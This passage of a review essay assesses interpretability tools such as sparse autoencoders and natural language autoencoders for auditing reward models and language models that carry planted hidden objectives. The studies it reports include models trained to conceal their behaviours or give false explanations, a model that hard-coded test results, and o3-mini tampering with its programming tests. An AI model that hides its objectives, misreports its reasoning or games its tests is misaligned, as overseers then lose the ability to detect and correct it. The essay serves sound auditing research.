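The remainder should contain everything that the atlas fails to reconstruct, not only a planted objective. On ordinary text, the atlas missed 59% of the variance in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, the two models that Wu and Che examined this way. It missed 31% to 53% even in the models it was trained on. A feature found in the remainder is therefore not necessarily specific to the model being examined.

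Wu and Che planted three objectives, one at a time, in both models: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and covertly advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The models acted on the planted objective in every test answer and in none of the control answers. For each objective, Wu and Che trained the second SAE on both kinds of answer and ranked its features by how much more active they were in the test answers.

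A feature related to the objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models together. Wu and Che did not try these alternatives on Qwen.

The comparison gives the atlas an advantage, because its second SAE learned its 4,096 features from the same answers that Wu and Che then used for the ranking. For the dessert objective on Mistral, those answers contained 17,056 tokens, or about four per feature. The ordinary SAE learned from 400 million tokens, nearly all of which must have come from other text. An SAE trained on a few hundred answers, many of them about one dessert, is likely to have a feature for that dessert. Training an ordinary SAE on the same answers without subtracting anything would show whether the atlas contributed.

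The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder did slightly better than the atlas on another of the paper's measures, the median activity ratio between test and control answers for the six top-ranked features. The ratio was 9.7 with the ordinary SAE, 10.7 with the crosscoder and 8.5 with the atlas.

The search also wasn't blind, because Wu and Che knew which answers showed the objective. Anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed the mousse, and counting words would probably have put "Lunaria" at the top of the list too. An investigator who doesn't know the objective would first have to find such a set of answers, which is most of the work.

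The passages that most strongly activate the top dessert feature include "Consider Lunaria Mousse", so the feature clearly relates to the brand. They don't show whether it responds only to promotion of the brand or to any mention of it. Testing the feature on a complaint about the mousse would show which. An objection to a classist joke would be a similar test for feature 1472 in the safety reward model.

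Wu and Che also steered the models away from the six top-ranked features during generation. The share of test answers showing the objective fell from 100% to 58.8% at a steering strength of 14, to 5.0% at 15, and to zero at 16. The control answers never started recommending desserts, but they may still have become worse, and Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic. They report no comparison with equally strong steering in random directions, which would show how much of the drop is due to these features in particular.

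They then used the method on Qwen without a planted objective. The remainder contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Steering against the group reduced the share of answers on social issues with law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%, and the refusal rate on political questions from 100% to 64%. The features evidently influence how Qwen writes about politics. It is hard to say whether they reflect an objective, because there is no planted objective to compare them with, and Mistral's remainder contained a similar group about protest permits and surveillance.

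The choice of reference models limits what the method can find, because any trait they all share becomes part of the atlas. Traits learned from reward models may often be shared in this way. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalised hedging, so policies trained on them might well share an aversion to it, and that aversion would count as normal in an atlas built from those policies.

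### Giving the features to an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether SAE features help an auditor who doesn't know what behaviour was planted in a model. They built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 planted behaviours. Some of these are objectives, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are closer to habits, such as flattery or becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. They also trained all the models not to admit the behaviour.

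The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and a language model checked whether any of them matched. Each combination of test model and tool got 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another language model write as many as 100 varied prompts and returned the test model's responses. Success rose to 51.6% when the prompts supplied the first words of the test model's answer, to 53.2% when they had the test model write the user's messages, and to 58.0% when they had it continue plain text. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, SAEs gave "little benefit" on any type of test model.

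The SAE tool was more limited than these prompting tools. It returned the labels of features that were active on 50 fixed prompts, after two rounds of filtering to remove noise. The agent could give the prompting tools a hint about what to explore, but it couldn't ask the SAE tool for the features active on a prompt it chose. If a behaviour appears only in certain conversations, the features related to it may not activate on 50 generic prompts. The SAE had also been trained on the original Llama, so it may have no feature for something the later training added. AuditBench therefore shows that a fixed list of features helps little, but an agent that could choose the prompts might do better.

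The features did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the test model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

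Another model was trained to pass impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In both cases the features identified a subject, but the agent still had to question the model to find out how it behaved on that subject.

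Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had viewed tools that look inside the model more favourably in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to their agents' success in investigating the model from Anthropic's blind exercise. But they studied one model with one objective, so AuditBench's 56 models are a better guide to what usually helps. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't let their agent search the training data, though, so we can't tell from AuditBench how SAE features compare with reading that data.

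### What the scoring counts

A success rate of 35.5% is less impressive with ten guesses per run than with one, because the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. A developer who received the same ten guesses without knowing the answer would have to investigate all of them. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. Anthropic included harmless models in a later blind exercise, where an auditor had to identify the three saboteurs among five models.

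The scoring also counts only the planted behaviour as correct. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the training data made some test models continue past their answer and invent the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. An agent that reported this flaw would have been right about the model but received no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate with chat alone, which they had reported as about 37% in March 2026, hardly changed.

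### Predicting the decisions of 720 models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured whether a description predicts what the model will do, instead of asking for a description of the planted behaviour. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows its own planted rule, which uses between one and four of the ten. For example, a rule might be to say yes when oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70.

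The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 new inputs. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to give false explanations that cite irrelevant information, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. Guessing would get about 50%.

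| What the investigator receives | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

The SAE features made no difference. Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the model was truthful and slightly misled the investigator when it wasn't. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each piece of information, helped in all three cases, as did a refinement called relevance patching. The margins of error are about two points, so the benefit of plain gradients is less certain than that of relevance patching.

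Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the decision on it. Write $\Delta$ for the accuracy that the best possible predictor gains from seeing the tool's output as well as the rest. This gain is never negative, and

$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

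The conditional mutual information, $I$, measures how much information the tool adds about the decision for someone who already has everything else. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if $I$ is zero, it can add nothing. This limit applies to a perfect reasoner, so a tool might still help GPT-5.1 by making explicit something that the ten decisions already imply.

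To see why the SAE tool failed, the researchers used the features to score each piece of information and checked whether the scores separated the pieces in the planted rule from the rest. The SAE scores did no better than chance (AUC of about 0.50), while the scores from gradients and relevance patching exceeded 0.79. The features mostly reflected what the input contained, such as a car's colour, whether or not the model used it.

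Part of this failure may come from the labels, because the researchers computed the SAE scores from features whose labels mention the piece of information in question. A feature that helps decide whether the risk is above 70 might be labelled "numbers", and the score would then leave it out. The SAEs were also trained on Gemma before it learned the rules. However, an automated research agent later tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours, some of them with SAE features, and found nothing much better than relevance patching.

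### Are unplanned objectives harder to find?

Zhong and colleagues argue that finding simple planted rules should be easier than a real audit, so failing to find them is a bad sign. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about their own test models. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its activations, while an objective that develops over long, varied training may be spread more widely.

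The way developers train a test model affects how hard it is to audit. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents about it, and others from conversations that demonstrate it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, one of which made them harder to audit. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method), with the same 14 planted behaviours in both. Because success varied so much with the training procedure, neither figure can be applied to objectives that nobody planted.

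Unplanned objectives could also be easier to find with SAEs in particular. A public SAE learns its features from the original model and ordinary text, so it is unlikely to have a feature for an arbitrary rule about oversight and risk scores, but it probably has several for flattery. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, for example, was already in the base model, and later training strengthened it.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on behaviours that nobody had planted. They had a language model search ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and propose causes. In one case, Gemma seemed to have been misled by the names of a function's parameters. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake. The researchers edited the prompt, sampled 30 new answers and measured whether the behaviour changed, which gave them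 a known answer to test the SAEs against.

Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the result of each edit from the original transcript. In some conditions it could also consult an SAE or one of two other tools that describe activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them, and both were already visible in the transcript.

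This doesn't prove that the tools work only on planted behaviours, because the task changed as well. An auditor in AuditBench has to discover what a model does, whereas Claude was told what the model did and had to judge why. Naming a subject that nobody thought to ask about can help an auditor discover a behaviour, as it did for AI regulation, but it doesn't help explain why the behaviour occurs. Most of the behaviours Claude judged were also simple mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations.

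A planted objective also differs from an unplanned one in that somebody wrote it down first, so AuditBench can score a guess by comparing it with the written description. The Diplomacy policy that duplicated its messages and diary entries may have had no objective that a sentence would capture, and two investigators could describe it differently without either being wrong.

Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting a flaw in the reward and letting the policy develop its own response, as Wang and colleagues did when o3-mini learned to tamper with its programming tests. Investigators who don't know about the flaw would then describe what the policy aims for and predict its behaviour in new situations, with and without SAE features. The researchers could score those predictions without having written down the objective.

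## How strong the checks were across the cases

The table lists the main studies, what each one claimed and how its researchers checked the claim.

| Study | What it described, and where the features came from | Claim | Main check | Baseline | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | GPT-J reward model; its own activations | It penalises URLs and "I don't know", and rewards thanks | Ablation and handmade answers | Unrelated answers | Part of nearly every score difference |
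| Shi and colleagues (SAFER) | Two Llama reward models; their own activations | 32 features track safety | Retraining on swapped labels | Random pairs; pairs with large reward gaps | How the original models compute the score |
| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | A reward model built on features | Scores are sums of readable features | Changing one weight | A random layer, for accuracy only | What most features mean |
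| SparseRM | Preferences read from chat models; public SAEs | Selected directions carry the preference | Accuracy | Random directions; whole activations | What most of the 256 directions mean |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models; their own activations | Brittle features cause flips | Suppressing features | Random features, in one model | Most paraphrase flips |
| Movva and colleagues (WIMHF) | Seven preference datasets; text embeddings | Annotators favour the labelled traits | Predicting choices; retraining | Inverse Constitutional AI; a reward model | About a third of the reward model's predictive gain |
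| Nagilla and colleagues | High-reward and low-reward texts; Llama's activations | Features mostly reflect complete solutions | Classifiers using surface cues | An ordinary SAE | Whether the features affect output |
| Du and colleagues | A policy before and after training; its own activations | A few features carry much of the gain | Steering and ablation | Random directions and features | Half the variance in the activations |
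| Wang and colleagues (toxic persona) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o; its own activations | One feature controls much of the misalignment | Steering in both directions | Aligned models | Factual errors; whether there is a goal |
| Yan and colleagues | Diplomacy transcripts; Gemma's activations | Trends in how the policy plays | Telling early passages from late ones | Hypotheses without SAE features | Whether the policy has an objective |
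| Wu and Che | Planted objectives; activations of several models | The top features match the objective | Ranking and steering | Ordinary SAE; crosscoder | Whether a blind search would work |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench) | Planted behaviours; a public SAE | SAEs help an auditor little | Blind guesses | Chat alone; prompting tools | How SAEs would do on chosen prompts |
| Zhong and colleagues (*Pando*) | Planted decision rules; public SAEs | SAE features add nothing | Predicting new decisions | Past decisions alone; gradients | How far poor labels caused the failure |

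The four questions about a feature description concern its labels, causes, completeness and simpler alternatives. WIMHF comes closest to answering all four, but it describes preference data rather than a reward model or a policy.

### What a good label score means

Labels written by a language model usually predict fairly well when a feature fires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label 200 random features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For each feature, another copy of GPT-4o-mini then read 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed from the label which ones did. It was right about 90% of the time.

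That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the 50 non-activating passages were random. The overly broad label "the word stop" would score close to 100%, since few random passages contain the word.

A good score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept in the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get label scores similar to those from trained networks. This is probably because even a random network produces different activations for different words, and a feature that fires on one word is easy to label.

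Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction, and the labels still scored 88%. They conclude that such scores can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features, so a high score is necessary at best. That seems right, but this version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the starting one. They also trained the encoder, which decides when features fire, without restriction. When they instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%.

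Averaging label scores over features can also be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recommend weighting each label's score by how often the feature fires. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, 64 are active on each token, and 50 of those are always the same ones, which nobody can describe. Good labels for all the others would cover 99.7% of the SAE's features but only 22% of those active on any given token. For a reward model, it would make more sense to weight each score by how much the feature contributes to the gap between two answers. None of the reward model studies graded labels this way.

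Riggs and Brinkmann tested their labels on new texts, as did Movva et al., while Shi et al. and Zhang et al. relied on GPT-4o's ratings.

### Four ways to test a cause

Ablation shows that a finished model uses a feature on the texts tested. It needs a control, such as the random features in the study of preference instability, because ablating a feature can disturb the model in other ways. Steering a feature far above its normal strength is weaker evidence than ablation.

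Changing a feature's weight in SARM can't show that the feature's label is right, because the formula guarantees the effect whatever the label is. Retraining on swapped labels is a good test of a claim about data but only indirect evidence about an existing reward model. Rewriting an answer comes closest to testing what a developer wants to know, such as whether adding a web address lowers the score, but it can't show which feature causes the effect.

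Combining a rewrite with ablation, as Riggs and Brinkmann did for the thank-you bonus, tests both the label and whether the model uses the features. None of the later reward model studies in the table used both methods on a better model, although doing so takes little effort.

Interventions on large groups of features need extra caution. Korznikov and colleagues used the RAVEL test, which replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. Trained SAEs scored about 0.73, as did SAEs whose directions were kept close to random ones. SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

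The last result is less impressive than it looks, because an edit that did nothing would leave every other fact unchanged and score about 0.5. Above that baseline, random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain. This still shows that a chosen group of features can change the output as intended even when no single feature represents anything. The same may be true of the 200 features that restored preferences after a trigger word. The toxic persona result is better in this respect, because steering with a single feature worked.

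### Reconstruction error and unexamined features

When the SAE sits directly before a linear scalar head, the score gap between two answers has three parts:

$$\text{gap} = \text{named features} + \text{other features} + \text{reconstruction error}.$$

Researchers can reduce the second part by examining more features, but reducing the third requires a better SAE or a design like SARM's. The second part can still be large in SARM, since Zhang and colleagues printed passages for only ten of its 65,536 features.

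A single percentage can hide how the parts combine. In the earlier example with the apology and the web address, the features add 2.8 points in favour of answer A and the error subtracts 1.4, so the real gap is 1.4. The features would then "explain" 200% of the preference. Reporting all three numbers in points would be clearer.

Reconstruction error may also matter more on unfamiliar text. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to recognise harmful requests. Training the probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation lowered its performance by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. Measuring the error on ordinary conversations could therefore understate its effect on the unfamiliar text that a reward model scores during policy training.

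A small error doesn't guarantee that the SAE found the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. TopK, the type that SARM uses, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types found 3 of the 3,200.

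I wouldn't apply the 7% to 9% to any SAE in the table. The artificial activations are very crowded, with one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one active feature for every 14 dimensions in the same paper's Gemma SAEs at a typical setting. Real features are also correlated, which could make them harder to separate. Still, an SAE's training loss favors representing common things over rare ones, and a hidden objective might show only in rare situations.

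### SAEs against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues mention the GPT-J study among several promising results, and note that each of these studies looked at one example in detail and that the baselines varied in rigour. In their own classification tests, SAE features showed no consistent advantage.

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They expected a classifier that uses a few readable features to be less likely than a linear probe to rely on accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and new harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction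 in capitals.

The linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature fitted even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team decided in 2025 to give SAE research a lower priority.

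The SAE did reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this, which presumably also made the linear probe more reliable. They add that Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe, so an SAE may not have been necessary.

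Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe another large evaluation, with 500 concepts. SAEs did worse than four simpler methods, including asking a language model, at detecting a concept, and worse than prompting and fine-tuning at making a model write about one. But they argue that all of these tests start with a concept already chosen. A developer who suspects that a reward model favours flattery can train a probe for flattery or rewrite some answers. Both methods require the developer to think of flattery first, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without needing one as a starting point.

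This is a fair reply, and describing a reward model is usually a search for unknown preferences. But the evidence that SAEs are good at that search is mixed. WIMHF found more predictive traits than Inverse Constitutional AI (Movva worked on both WIMHF and the position paper). However, SAE features helped AuditBench's auditor little, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found odd reward model biases without an SAE. So the best evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool comes from describing data. Smith and colleagues likewise found them at least as useful for investigating datasets as models.

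Searching a large dictionary also turns up matches by chance. Korznikov and colleagues searched about 74,000 features for the one that best separated texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. At one setting, the best feature of the trained SAE classified 70% of texts correctly, and so did the best feature of an SAE with random directions. The best feature of an SAE with a random encoder classified 65% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A study that ranks 65,536 features by how much they differ between two sets of answers should therefore run the same ranking on a random dictionary. The SARM and SparseRM studies compared their accuracy with random versions, but neither labelled the random features to see whether they looked just as meaningful.

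### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two copies of the model they want to examine. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $t$ of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an approximation $\hat h(t)$. Training minimises the average of

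$$\|h-\hat h(t)\|_2^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller, so it is a policy too and can learn to write whatever helps the reconstructor. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

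Descriptions can express things that no single feature covers. The researchers had an agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide this. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this with an NLA without seeing any training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward model bias. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found, and agents that could search only the pretraining data did well without it.

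The comparison also favours the NLA because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model. The verbalizer already had the planted knowledge in its weights, so it might mention reward model biases without reading them from an activation. An NLA at a later layer named specific biases but didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation does matter. Feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer would be a better test.

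NLAs might also be useful for comparing a policy before and after training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

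*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. The paper imagines a natural language autoencoder writing that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the error would change only because the new words changed the reconstructed activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

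This contrasts with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a "Texas" feature before it answered "Austin". Researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* provides the most direct evidence that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct well even when most of its claims are false. The post describes two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false claims. They explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively. But when Claude Opus 4.8 compared their descriptions with the original texts,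 it rated only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's as true. Reinforcement learning had improved the first NLA's reconstruction but lowered its share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

The false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67% of the variance. This was a small model with little training data, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were rated as plausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Slava Chalnev, who developed the method independently. Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

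Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they checked their case studies in other ways. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of evidence but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention.

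They also argue that independent checks are missing where people most need them, as with a hidden objective in a deployed model. I think this is slightly overstated. Nobody can look up such a model's true objective, but researchers can use a proposed objective to predict what the model will do in new situations, then test those predictions.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks descriptions against independently known facts, such as the age group of a blog's author or the native language of an essay's writer. This can show whether a description contains correct information about the text, but not whether the model used that information.

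The argument also applies to feature labels, but in a different way. An SAE reconstructs activations without using the labels, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the labels are right. Labels are usually tested by whether they predict when a feature fires. If a label is meant only to describe when the feature fires, this test can show that it is wrong. Each feature also gets its own score, whereas an NLA's error is a single number for a whole description, so labels are easier to check in this respect than an NLA's sentences.

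An accurate label for a feature doesn't establish the feature's role. For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld suggest listing claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and marking untested claims about its role as hypotheses. Reward model researchers could do the same with a table that gives each feature's label, how well the label predicts firing on new texts, and how much ablating the feature changes the gap between answers' scores. A blank in the last column would show that nobody had tested the feature's effect.
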